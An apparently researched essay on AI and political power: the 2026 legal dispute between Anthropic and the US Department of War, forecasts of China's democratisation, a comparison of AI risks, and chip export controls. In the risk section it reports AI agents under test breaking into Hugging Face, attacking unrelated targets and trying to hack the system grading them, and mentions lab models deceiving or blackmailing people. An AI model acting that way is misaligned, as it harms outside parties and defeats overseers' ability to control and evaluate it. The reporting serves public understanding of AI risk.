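In 2026 the American government and Anthropic fought openly over two of the practices that Amodei most fears. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* recounts the dispute, which was about what the department could do with Claude.

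Anthropic says the department began using Claude in March 2025 under a policy written for government customers, then insisted that September on permission for "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

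The department refused to accept even those two. On 27 February 2026 President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced on social media that they intended to remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. In March, Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk under two different laws. The department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and banned contractors from using them in work for the department.

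Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, defended the decision on CNBC in November. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that he said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, work that many of the department's suppliers do. These restrictions are much broader than the two Anthropic says it insisted on. The accounts conflict, unless Michael was describing terms that Anthropic had already offered to drop.

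The department's position can be defended on democratic grounds, since voters choose the president and Congress but not Anthropic's leaders. If a company can decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out, it has the kind of unaccountable power that led Amodei to put AI companies on his own list. Commanders also need to know that their software will do what they ask in an emergency.

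Anthropic argues that "lawful" is too weak a limit because the law has not caught up with AI. In his essay a month earlier, Amodei had written that it would probably be constitutional for the government to record every conversation in public. Until now nobody could have listened to all the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out the political loyalties of much of the population. A contract for all lawful uses might permit this.

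These arguments are about what the contract should say. Someone could agree with the department about the terms, and about its right to find another supplier, and still object to the designation. Anthropic would have lost only one customer if the department had just ended the contract, but the designation also forced other companies to stop using Anthropic's products in their work for the department.

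### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin struck down one of the designations on 27 August. The law behind it covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found that openly enforcing contract terms did not fit that description. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that she also found the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out about AI policy. According to a CNN report quoted in CDR Salamander's *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026), she ruled that the company should have had a chance to respond before the designation.

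On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law in that case is broader. It covers the risk that anyone, not only an adversary, might sabotage a product, add functions to it with malicious intent, take data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that a company manipulates a model when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on what the company does, not why.

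The majority rejected the retaliation claim. It reasoned that the department had kept doing business with Anthropic through years of public advocacy, and had acted only when the contract talks failed. It also accepted that a chance to respond afterwards was enough, because the government had a legitimate need to act quickly. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate", like the words around it, should cover only subversive or deceptive acts, and warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that honestly enforced restrictions it disliked.

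On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, argued that the court would probably agree to the rehearing because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling leaves the ban in force for now.

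### Whether democratic institutions corrected the abuse

People who think the form of government is what matters argue that courts, elections and a free press give people outside the government a way to discover abuses and stop them. This argument can hold even if democracies sometimes abuse AI. Anthropic's dispute with the US military offers some support for it. The company publicly refused a demand from the military, sued the government and won one of its two cases. A Republican president had nominated the judge who dissented in the other. Anthropic also went public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, while its lawsuit continued.

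Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, had a very different experience after he criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in October 2020. Days later the authorities halted a share offering by his company Ant Group that would have been the world's largest, and he almost disappeared from public view for about three months. He did not take the government to court, and no independent judge could have heard the case if he had.

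But the American courts were deciding how the government may treat a supplier. Neither court ruled on whether the government may use AI for mass surveillance or let machines make decisions about killing. Even if Anthropic wins completely, the department can buy a model from a company that sets no limits on these uses. The September ruling may also discourage suppliers from setting such limits. National Law Review points out that the court's reading could cover ordinary commercial features, such as a software company's ability to push updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

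The courts were also slow compared with the technology. The 180 days for removing Claude would have run out around the start of September, before the appeals court ruled. Judges tend to defer to the executive on national security, and citizens can rarely challenge a surveillance programme they don't know about. The press learned of this dispute because the company was willing to fight in public. Voters cannot replace the president until November 2028, and Amodei thinks powerful AI may well exist by then.

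So the institutions did much more to protect a wealthy company's right to object than to protect the public from what it objected to. Congress could protect the public better by legally limiting AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei supports new civil liberties legislation for this purpose, and perhaps a constitutional amendment. Such a law would also answer the department's best argument, because elected representatives would set the limits rather than a supplier.

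## China's political future and what it would change

Whether China becomes democratic before it has powerful AI matters to people who fear autocracy rather than China as a nation. If powerful AI comes first, the CCP will have it and could use it to make a later change of government less likely. People have been forecasting China's political future for decades, mostly badly, which suggests that no one should be very confident now.

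### Whether growth leads to democracy

Many Western scholars and politicians once expected economic growth to make China democratic. The idea comes from modernisation theory. In its classic statement, the 1959 article *Some Social Requisites of Democracy*, Seymour Martin Lipset found that democracies were on average richer, more urban and better educated than dictatorships. He suggested that wealth enlarges the middle class and makes the poor less desperate, and that education makes people more tolerant of their opponents.

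Wealth and democracy could go together even if growth never brought down a dictator, as Przeworski and Limongi explained in *Modernization* (1997). Suppose every dictatorship has a 2% chance of becoming democratic each year, whatever its income. Suppose also that 10% of poor democracies collapse each year but only 0.1% of rich ones do. If *a* is the yearly rate of transition to democracy and *b* the rate of collapse, then

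long-run share of countries that are democracies = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

By that count, 17% of poor countries and 95% of rich ones are democracies, even though growth has had no effect on dictators. In data from 135 countries between 1950 and 1990, dictatorships were likewise no more likely to become democratic as they got richer, but democracies were more likely to survive as they did.

Boix and Stokes (2003) disputed the finding about dictatorships. Using data going back to the nineteenth century, they found that growth did make a transition to democracy more likely. They estimated that some dictatorships that had developed in recent decades could be expected to democratize as little as three years after reaching an income of $12,000 per person.

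All of this work compares countries that differ in lasting ways, such as their religion or colonial history, which might make some of them both rich and democratic. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008), in *Income and Democracy*, removed such differences by comparing each country only with itself over time. They asked whether a country became more democratic when its income rose unusually fast, rather than why Denmark is both richer and freer than Egypt. The relationship between income and democracy disappeared in this comparison. The two did rise together over the past 500 years, which they attribute to historical events that put some countries on a path to both.

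Gundlach and Paldam, in *Income and Democracy. A Comment*, argue that this method was bound to find no effect, and that a small change to it reveals a strong one. Cervellati and colleagues, in *Income, Democracy, and Critical Junctures*, found that income does affect democracy, but differently in former colonies than in other countries. Even if growth helps democracy on average, an average over many countries and decades is a poor basis for predicting the year in which one country will change.

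### Forecasts of freedom and collapse

In 1996 Henry Rowen, an economist at Stanford, predicted that China would become a democracy "around 2015", according to Reason (2013). In *The Growth of Freedoms in China* (2001), Rowen described this more modestly as a prediction that Freedom House would rate China at least Partly Free by then. In *When Will the Chinese People Be Free?* (2007), he kept that date and added that China would be Free by 2025.

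Rowen based this on the countries with incomes above $8,000 per person in 2005. Excluding those that had become rich from oil, all were at least Partly Free, and all but Singapore were Free, the Chicago Tribune reported. China has since passed $8,000, at least after adjusting for its lower prices, but it missed both dates and was still Not Free in 2025.

Rowen had used differences between countries to predict how one country would change, a step that Acemoglu and his co-authors questioned. Few dictatorships without oil had become rich by 2005, so his pattern was also weak evidence of what happens when one does. In *How Will China Democratize?*, the political scientist Minxin Pei advised asking how China might become free before asking when. He also warned against underestimating the CCP's determination and ability to keep power, which has proved much more accurate than the predicted dates.

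Those who predicted collapse did no better. In *The Coming Collapse of China* (2001), the lawyer Gordon Chang predicted that the CCP would fall within about ten years. In March 2015 David Shambaugh, a leading American scholar of the party, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that the endgame of communist rule had begun. He pointed to rich Chinese moving abroad, harsher repression, officials who merely went through the motions, corruption and stalled economic reform. The party still rules, and Xi has become more dominant. Shambaugh said he could not predict when the end would come, so events have not strictly refuted him. But a forecast with no time limit is little help in predicting who will govern China when powerful AI arrives.

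### Whether Western engagement failed

If economic growth was going to change China's politics, foreign trade would help. President Clinton made this argument in March 2000 while urging Congress to normalise trade with China. He said people with the power to realise their dreams would demand a greater say.

In *The China Reckoning* (2018), the former American officials Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner concluded that policy towards China had rested on false hopes. Trade had not opened up Chinese politics, and neither diplomacy nor American military power had persuaded Beijing to accept an international order led by the United States.

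The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston replied in *The Failures of the "Failure of Engagement" with China* (2019) that critics were judging engagement by a goal it mostly did not have. He argued that officials mainly wanted China to join international institutions and follow their rules, which it did more than the critics admitted. 中国民主季刊 (2025), a quarterly on Chinese democracy, likewise says that engagement involved complicated calculations of interest. Johnston may be right about officials' aims, but Clinton's speech shows that at least one president also sold the policy to the public as a way to change China's politics.

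Patel judges engagement by whether it made people better off. By the World Bank's count, nearly 800 million people in China escaped extreme poverty over four decades, which would be an enormous achievement even if China never held a free election. But China's own reforms were probably the main cause, and growth also helped pay for the surveillance system and the navy. Engagement didn't bring democracy, though nobody can know whether a China without Western trade would have become democratic.

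### Why the regime has lasted

The political scientist Andrew Nathan was among those who expected the CCP to fall after the Tiananmen massacre of 1989. Nathan (2003), in *Authoritarian Resilience*, tried to explain why it hadn't. He mainly credited institutionalisation, meaning that rules had come to constrain how the party worked. Jiang Zemin was handing over power on schedule to Hu Jintao, his heir apparent for ten years. The party increasingly promoted officials for their competence, and it interfered less in the work of specialised agencies.

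The Chinese government had also given citizens safe ways to complain. In 1999 they brought 98,600 lawsuits against government agencies, and won or got a favourable settlement in roughly 27% to 40% of cases. Such channels direct anger at local officials, and because people use them individually, they do little to unite opponents. Nathan raised the possibility that authoritarian government could survive even in a modern economy.

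In the same issue of the *Journal of Democracy*, Bruce Gilley, in *China's Changing of the Guard* (2003), argued that these reforms fell far short of what a rapidly modernising country needed. Nathan himself later put more weight on the regime's weaknesses. Nathan (2009), in *Authoritarian Impermanence*, says it suffers from a "birth defect": even its supporters know that it has never let the public vote on its authority. He thought change would probably come through a rupture, and that three things would have to coincide:

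- many discontented citizens, perhaps because of unemployment or a national humiliation;
- an event that signalled to them that it was time to act;
- a split among the leaders that weakened their response.

In their exchange *Authoritarian Resilience Revisited* (2019), the political scientist Joseph Fewsmith told Nathan that rules had never really governed the struggle for power among top leaders. Jiang introduced an age limit in 1997, when he was 71 himself, and used it to force out a rival. Five years later he lowered the limit and removed another rival. Fewsmith thought the regime had survived because one leader after another concentrated power in himself. Nathan replied that he had only tried to explain why the system hadn't yet collapsed, and never said it would last forever. He also thought Xi had gained power mostly by using the party's institutions, and that a third term for Xi would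 be a single break with the age rules.

The 2022 party congress supported Fewsmith's argument. Xi took a third term, kept a 72-year-old general on the Politburo and promoted a 69-year-old diplomat to it, while two less favoured leaders retired at 67. But if concentrated power explains the regime's survival, its stability now depends heavily on Xi. In *China in Xi's "New Era"* (2018), the political scientist Susan Shirk considers regular succession the most important source of the resilience that Nathan described, and says Xi was taking the country back to personal rule.

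### Xi's power and the 2027 congress

Xi turned 73 in 2026 and has no obvious successor. Czin writes in *Burying Deng* (2025) that Xi has methodically bent or broken the norms that limited Chinese politics after Mao. For example, Xi delayed a major party meeting, the Third Plenum, until well into 2024. Czin thinks Xi has rebuilt the system for control and does not want another revolution like Mao's.

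Xi has purged the military especially hard. *Terminal Authority*, by Ajirotutu, Cheung and colleagues, reported in July 2025 that purges had halved the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, but found no sign that Xi's authority had weakened. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of two more members, including Zhang Youxia, the most senior general. That left only Xi and one other of the seven members appointed in 2022.

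In *China Against China*, Czin (2025) describes one group of observers that sees Xi as a second Mao and another that thinks disgruntled colleagues could remove him at any time. The purges fit both views. Only a very powerful leader could dismiss so many generals, but Xi had promoted many of them himself, so he either chose badly or came to distrust people he had once relied on.

The next party congress is due in the autumn of 2027, when Xi will be 74. He could take a fourth term without naming an heir, leaving the succession open into the 2030s, or he could promote a younger leader and risk creating a rival. Fewsmith warned in 2019 that the longer Xi's group held power, the more eager those it excluded would be to exploit his mistakes, though at the time he and Nathan saw no imminent danger to the system.

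Public discontent could also threaten the CCP's rule. Asia Society Policy Institute's *China 2026* (2026) leaves open whether the party can keep its legitimacy amid inequality and persistent youth unemployment. Nathan listed unemployment as a possible cause of mass discontent, but by his account a threat to the party's rule would also require a triggering event and a divided leadership.

### What surveys can show

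Surveys suggest that the CCP is very popular. Nathan cited one from 1993 in which 94.1% of respondents agreed that people should trust and obey the government because it served their interests. But respondents may not feel safe telling strangers what they think, and some may treat a survey like a school exam with a correct answer, as Truex (2025) explains in *What We Know About Public Opinion in China*.

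Researchers can give people some protection with a list experiment, which doesn't ask anyone directly about Xi. They show one group three harmless statements and ask how many, but not which, each person agrees with. A second group gets the same three statements plus "I support Xi Jinping". If the first group agrees with 1.80 statements on average and the second with 2.47, the difference of 0.67 implies that about 67% of the second group support Xi.

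Truex describes a study by Carter, Carter and Schick in which about 95% of people expressed support for Xi when asked directly, but only 65% to 70% did in a list experiment. Other studies have found a much smaller gap or none. Truex thinks that support is broad but that surveys exaggerate it.

People who oppose the regime also don't necessarily want democracy. In another study, by Jee and Zhang, about 42% of respondents opposed the present authoritarian system, but about half of these also rejected multiparty democracy. Many of these critics had high status that depended on the party-state and worried about losing it.

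These figures come mostly from online panels, which overrepresent young, urban and educated people. Truex has never seen a survey that adequately represents Tibetans or Uyghurs. Large face-to-face surveys with foreign partners have become harder to arrange, though researchers can still ask about some subjects. Between October 2025 and January 2026, Zeller, Sexton and Liu surveyed 2,506 people about international relations for *Threat and Opportunity* (2026).

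It is also unclear what people mean when they say they trust a government they cannot remove. Li (2025), in *Political Trust in China*, interprets this trust as a hope that the government will behave well, which differs from a voter's expectation because citizens cannot withdraw it. Nathan suggested that some people who must obey may persuade themselves that they do so willingly.

Truex concludes that the regime is probably not on the brink of collapse. That seems right, but in Kuran's account a revolution depends on how many others must be protesting before each person joins in. List experiments can reveal hidden opinions, but they cannot measure that threshold.

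### Political change and the arrival of AI

Suppose, for illustration, that China has a constant yearly chance *r* of becoming a democracy. The chance that this happens within *n* years is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

| Yearly chance of a democratic transition | Within 3 years | Within 10 years | Within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 10% | 22% |
| 2% | 6% | 18% | 40% |
| 4% | 12% | 34% | 64% |

Nobody knows the true rate, but 2% may be too high for China. *Ruling Parties and Durable Authoritarianism*, a study of 135 regimes between 1975 and 2000, found that autocracies with well-established ruling parties tended to last longer. The CCP has ruled for 77 years, longer than the Soviet communists did. If the CCP fell, another autocracy might replace it, as has happened in about half of past cases.

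Amodei wrote in January 2026 that powerful AI could be one or two years away, and he told Patel the next month that he was 90% confident it would arrive within ten years. Even if China's yearly chance of becoming a democracy is 4%, it will almost certainly still be an autocracy in two years, and probably in ten. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, and their combined forecast was an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. At 2% a year, China would have about a one in three chance of becoming a democracy by then.

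Amodei similarly complains that AI could go from a toy to a "country of geniuses" in the years Congress may take to pass a law. Political change in a dictatorship is even harder to predict than legislation, because it tends to come suddenly.

The yearly chance is therefore unlikely to be constant. Suppose it is 0.5% in an ordinary year but 15% in a year when the top leader dies or loses power. Over 25 years with one such event, the total chance would be about 25%, and more than half of that would come from the year of the event. Over three years without such an event, the total would be 1.5%. For someone who expects powerful AI by 2029, the main question is then whether Xi will still be in charge, and a man of his age with excellent medical care will probably still be alive.

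Powerful AI could reduce China's chance of becoming a democracy without eliminating it. If the yearly chance were 2% until powerful AI arrived and 0.5% afterwards, and AI came in three years, the chance of China becoming a democracy within 25 years would be about 16%, compared with 40% if AI had no effect. If AI had this effect, an early arrival would give the CCP the technology while it still ruled and make it harder to remove later.

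### Whether AI could weaken the regime

AI might also raise the chance of political change. Amodei hopes AI will make dictatorship unworkable, as he believes industrialisation made feudalism unworkable. Modernisation theory suggests how that might happen. An industrial economy needs millions of educated people, who are hard to govern without their consent.

But this depends on the economy needing skilled workers. If AI did most of their work, China could come to resemble the oil states that Rowen left out, as Drago and Laine's comparison with the resource curse suggests. Growth from AI would then be less likely to lead to democracy than growth from factories, which has not made China democratic so far.

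The comparison with feudalism is also a poor guide to timing. Feudal institutions declined over centuries, and industry was not always the reason. Serfdom had largely disappeared in England before 1600, long before the first factories, while Russia kept it until 1861. Even if a similar process occurs, it could come far too late to affect who controls the first powerful AI.

Some people also hope that AI will give citizens a tool their government cannot control, as people once hoped the internet would. In March 2000, Clinton joked that China's efforts to control the internet were like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall. China largely succeeded in controlling it, by blocking foreign sites and making Chinese companies responsible for what their users posted. The internet also gave the police records of what people read and whom they talked to. Patel thinks the internet favoured authoritarian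 countries more than people expected and that AI might have the opposite effect, but says this is hard to predict.

Amodei hopes that personal AI might bring down authoritarian governments from within, but he also described a milder possibility to Patel. If the economy came to depend on everyone having capable AI, a government might not be able to keep power while denying its people private use of it, and so would have to tolerate more freedom than it wants.

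Even the milder version holds only if political and economic uses are hard to separate. China separated them fairly well on the internet, where people can shop and run businesses but cannot organise an opposition party. Its chatbots already work in a similar way, and mostly refuse to help with political organising in China.

Some people will get around these limits by running an uncensored model on their own computers. A user could use it to learn about 1989, translate foreign news and get advice on hiding her identity. But she could not use it to find out how many of her neighbours would join a protest. For that, she and her neighbours would have to communicate, and the state can monitor or shut down the network even if it cannot see what is on her computer.

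Still, Fewsmith expects a centralised government to have growing trouble managing a society as diverse as China's, even with new technical tools. Amodei proposes only to think of ten approaches, try them and see which work, if any. Looking for such approaches is sensible, but the internet's history is a reason not to count on them.

### Three possible futures

If the CCP stays in power, Amodei's warning applies in full. He thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism "may even be the default outcome" within China. But one-party rule can take different forms. Nathan wrote in 2003 that China had moved from totalitarianism to a more ordinary authoritarian regime, with less control over private speech and conduct. Truex thinks a leader who favours moderate reforms may have an opening after Xi, because many high-status Chinese would like the state to interfere less.

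If party colleagues could again restrain the leader, China's neighbours would have reason to worry less, even though V-Dem might still call the country a closed autocracy. People in China would also benefit, but less securely, because the surveillance system would still exist and the next leader could use it as he liked.

Liberalisation might go further and end in democracy without a dramatic collapse. Nathan wrote in 2009 that China's human rights lawyers hoped for this, as did others who thought the party might become bound by its own courts and media. He doubted it, because party leaders had concluded from Tiananmen that they should never negotiate with society as an equal. In July 2015 police began detaining or questioning about 300 rights lawyers and activists, which closed off much of this route.

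A democratic China would greatly reduce the fear of what AI might do to people there, but it might do less to end the rivalry with other countries. An elected government would have to take public opinion into account, and Zeller and colleagues found that the Chinese public has a negative opinion of the United States. Truex reports an online survey in which about 55% found armed unification with Taiwan acceptable, though just as many accepted the status quo.

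A transition to democracy could itself be dangerous. In *Democratization and the Danger of War* (1995), the political scientists Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder found that countries in the early stages of becoming democratic were more likely to go to war than countries whose political systems were not changing. Other researchers have disputed how general this is. If it applies to China, a transition might be most dangerous just as powerful AI is arriving, although a successful one would make the world safer later.

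The CCP could also fall without anything stable to replace it. In a review of two books that question the regime's stability, Andrew Nathan warned that an authoritarian successor that relied more on raw power might be even harder for the West to deal with than today's relatively disciplined government (quoted in Weatherhead East Asian Institute, *In Foreign Affairs, Andrew J. Nathan Assesses Two Books*, 2026). The case for hoping that the CCP collapses because of AI therefore depends partly on who would get its AI.

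When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, nuclear weapons were left in four of the new states, and it took years of negotiation to bring them all under Russian control. AI could be harder to secure, because an official or engineer with access to a model's weights could copy them in hours. Any faction that captured the data centres could also use them to monitor its rivals. But a China in turmoil would struggle to supply the electricity, engineers and chips needed to train new models, so it would be less likely to take the lead in AI. The greater risk would be that someone stole or recklessly used the AI it already had.

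## Whether this is the main danger, and which policies follow

Dictatorship is only one of the dangers of powerful AI. If the Chinese state were collapsing, for example, a terrorist or a rival general might steal one of its AI systems and might be unable to control it. Calling dictatorship the main danger requires comparing it with the others, and the comparison affects policy because some measures that reduce one danger make another worse.

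### Four dangers

| Danger | Evidence so far | Worst outcome people fear | Whether people could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use by autocrats | Governments already use AI for repression, but nobody has shown that it makes a regime permanent | Worldwide totalitarian lock-in | Usually, unless the regime achieved lock-in |
| Loss of control | AI agents have attacked computers that nobody told them to attack | Human extinction, or permanent rule by AI | Probably not, once AI was stronger than its opponents |
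| Misuse by small groups | Hackers use AI, but no publicly known biological attack has depended on it | A pandemic that kills millions or more | Not the deaths, though survivors could rebuild |
| Power of AI companies | A few companies control the best models, but none has tried to take over a state | Rule by a company or its chief executive | Yes, while governments remain stronger |

The evidence of serious harm from AI is strongest for its use by autocrats. In Xinjiang, officials sent thousands of people to camps after a computer system flagged them. But nobody has yet observed AI making an autocracy impossible to remove.

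Evidence about loss of control used to come mostly from laboratory tests, in which models deceived or blackmailed people. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing a large group of AI agents for hacking skill when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei writes that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that graded them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could hijack computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

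The incident is strong evidence that a leading developer can fail to contain its own systems, but weaker evidence that AI would try to take over the world. METR, a nonprofit that investigated the attack, judged that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

Experts disagree about how likely AI is to turn on people. Amodei rejects the argument that training will inevitably make AI seek power. He argues that models learn a variety of humanlike characters from text rather than pursuing a single goal. He still thinks some systems could become persistently destructive, perhaps by reaching a bizarre moral conclusion or imitating a rebellious machine from science fiction. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, replies that pessimists never needed to assume a single goal, because power is useful for almost any set of goals. He expects the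 humanlike quirks to fade as AI improves. Both think a catastrophe is possible and differ mainly over how hard it will be to avoid.

Small groups need much less power to cause destruction than to rule. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to produce anthrax and Ebola. Although one member had trained in virology at Kyoto University, the cult lacked the expertise to succeed. Amodei fears that AI could supply that expertise through weeks of step-by-step advice. Defence is difficult because a virus spreads by itself, while governments have to organise vaccines and treatment for huge numbers of people.

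Companies have much less coercive power than states, but the British East India Company ruled much of India with its own army until 1858. AI companies also affect the other three dangers, since a company would probably have built the model that an autocrat or terrorist used, or that escaped human control.

Nobody can calculate how likely the worst outcomes are, because none of them has happened. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord guessed that AI with the wrong aims had a 1 in 10 chance of destroying humanity's long-term potential within a century, compared with 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics. Caplan's 5% guess for a lasting world totalitarian government covered a thousand years, so it is not directly comparable with Ord's figures.

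Surveys do not settle whether this is the main danger either. In the AI Impacts survey of 2023, 73% of researchers thought that rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern, and the same share thought so about AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses. The median researcher gave a 5% or 10% chance, depending on the question's wording, that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe.

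Autocrats' use of AI is therefore the most certain of the four dangers, but not clearly the worst. It causes the most suffering today, but loss of control is at least as strong a candidate for a disaster from which humanity could never recover.

### Whether winning would keep democracies free

Mowshowitz argues that powerful AI would undermine the foundations of democracy everywhere, whichever country built it. That would include a democracy that was first to build powerful and obedient AI, and so seemed to have escaped both loss of control and foreign domination.

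He thinks people keep one another in check partly because of their limits. A person can be in only one place at a time, has to work with others who may not cooperate, and eventually dies. Power often becomes unbalanced even with these limits. AI systems don't have them, and copies of the same model might coordinate almost perfectly. Anyone who controlled an AI system capable of taking over could use it to take over. He expects AI to acquire a growing share of resources, and influence with them, even if it only takes part peacefully in the economy.

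Kulveit and colleagues' concern goes further than Amodei's warning that democratic governments might abuse AI. A law can forbid abuse, but somebody has to be able to make the government obey it. If soldiers and workers lost their leverage, citizens might still be able to vote but have no way to enforce the result, and beating China would not solve that problem.

Regime type would still matter, because citizens of a democracy can use their leverage while they have it. They could, for example, pass laws limiting the government or vote for the public to own a share of the AI companies. People in China have no such opportunity. A victory for the democracies would therefore give them a chance to preserve freedom, though they might not take it.

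Bauschard also points out that Amodei warns AI could escape human control, but mostly imagines systems that obey the state when he discusses China. Bauschard asks why, if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances, we should assume that the United States will still control it. Amodei does say that projects linked to the CCP would risk losing control of their AI, and could dominate democracies only if they avoided this, but an American victory would also depend on keeping control.

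### Racing or slowing down

A country that slows down to make its AI safer may allow a rival to catch up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing gives a 10% chance of loss of control and a 5% chance of authoritarian lock-in. Slowing down alone gives 6% and 8%. If a loss of control counts as 1 unit of harm and lock-in as *w* units, the expected harm in hundredths of a unit is

racing: 10 + 5*w*

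slowing alone: 6 + 8*w*.

| | Loss of control | Lock-in | Expected harm if equally bad | Expected harm if lock-in is twice as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 10% | 5% | 15 | 20 |
| Slowing alone | 6% | 8% | 14 | 22 |
| Verified joint slowdown | 6% | 5% | 11 | 16 |

Slowing alone is better if lock-in and extinction are equally bad, but racing is better if lock-in is twice as bad. The choice changes when *w* is 4/3, so two people who agree on every probability can still disagree about what to do. Extinction would end every human life, while people under a locked-in dictatorship would survive and might one day be free. But someone could reasonably think that endless generations of terror would be worse than extinction.

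Small changes in the probabilities can also change the answer. If China's AI could escape control too, an American slowdown might cut the risk of losing control only to 8%. Racing would then be better even if losing control and lock-in were equally bad, with an expected harm of 15 against 16 for slowing alone. But racing might make an American autocracy more likely. If that raised the risk of lock-in from racing to 7%, slowing alone would be better even if lock-in were twice as bad as losing control, with an expected harm of 22 against 24 for racing.

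A joint slowdown beats both alternatives in the table because neither side gains on the other, but in practice one side might cheat. Suppose undetected cheating has probability *q* and would raise the chance of lock-in to 12%. With lock-in counted as twice as bad, the expected harm of a joint slowdown is 16 + 14*q*, which is lower than the expected harm of racing if *q* is below about 29%. Inspectors would therefore need to be good enough to make a secret programme unlikely to succeed, though not perfect.

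### Withholding chips

Training an advanced model takes a great many specialised chips, and few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. Export controls, which legally limit sales of such chips and equipment to named countries, take advantage of how few suppliers there are. Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House and then joined Anthropic, told a Senate committee that chips and chip-making tools were the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China could catch up (Chhabra 2025).

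Chips also limit how widely a country can use a model after training or stealing it. A country with a tenth as many chips can run roughly a tenth as many copies of the same model.

Export controls therefore address the danger of conquest better than the danger of repression. Even a country short of chips could use a small model to read its citizens' messages, and facial recognition already works on modest hardware. Controls might prevent China from building the world's best AI while doing little to protect the people its police are watching.

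Supporters of sales say that a ban gives Chinese companies a reason to build their own chips, which could eventually compete with Nvidia's worldwide. Sales also pay for American research. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. Amodei compares this approach to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. He thinks China is several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity, and that events in those years will probably determine who builds powerful AI.

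The strength of both arguments depends on when powerful AI arrives. If it comes within three years, China will have little time to replace the chips it can't buy, and selling them would help China when that help is most dangerous. If it takes fifteen years, controls might help create a Chinese chip industry that no foreign government could restrict. Keeping China dependent is unlikely to work in either case, because Beijing sees the danger and is paying companies to end that dependence.

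The release of a strong, cheap model by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025 became the main test case for export controls on advanced chips. Critics took it as proof that the controls had failed. Amodei told ChinaTalk that it made them even more important, because three to five American companies had been able to build such models and now one Chinese company could too. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. His statement is good evidence that the controls constrained DeepSeek, but nobody knows what the company would have built without them.

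Smugglers also evade the controls. CNAS estimated that they brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, Anthropic attributes part of China's success in staying close to smuggling and the use of foreign data centres. Amodei would tighten the rules on both. The controls seem to have reduced China's computing power much more than they have delayed its models, which are only months behind.

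The United States has nonetheless loosened its export controls on AI chips. Since October 2022 it has required licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, and officials refused most applications. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, then a generation behind its best chip, to approved Chinese customers if the US government got 25% of the revenue. The next month, the Commerce Department began to judge applications for such chips case by case. It required independent testing in the United States and limited shipments to China to half the volume sold to American customers.

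In February 2026 Nvidia reported that Washington had approved small amounts of H200s for China, but that the company had not yet earned anything from them and did not know whether Beijing would let them in. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supported two bills that were before Congress. OVERWATCH would let Congress block chip sales as it can block arms sales, and MATCH would press allies to restrict chip-making equipment as tightly as the United States does. By November Amodei was urging the government to keep the controls it still had.

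The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces export controls partly to the belief that whoever first gets human-level AI will win everything. Without that belief, delaying China by some months may not be worth the lost sales and the hostility. But people can support the controls without seeing AI development as a race. Mowshowitz, for example, agrees with Amodei about export controls but thinks Amodei's aggressively adversarial description of China makes a good outcome less likely.

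### A lead held by democracies

Amodei wants to use the time gained through export controls. In January he described a lead as a buffer that democracies could "spend" on building powerful AI more carefully. By September he was saying explicitly that companies in democracies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead of projects linked to the CCP. A seven-month lead would allow up to seven months of extra safety work before China caught up, and a two-year lead would allow much more.

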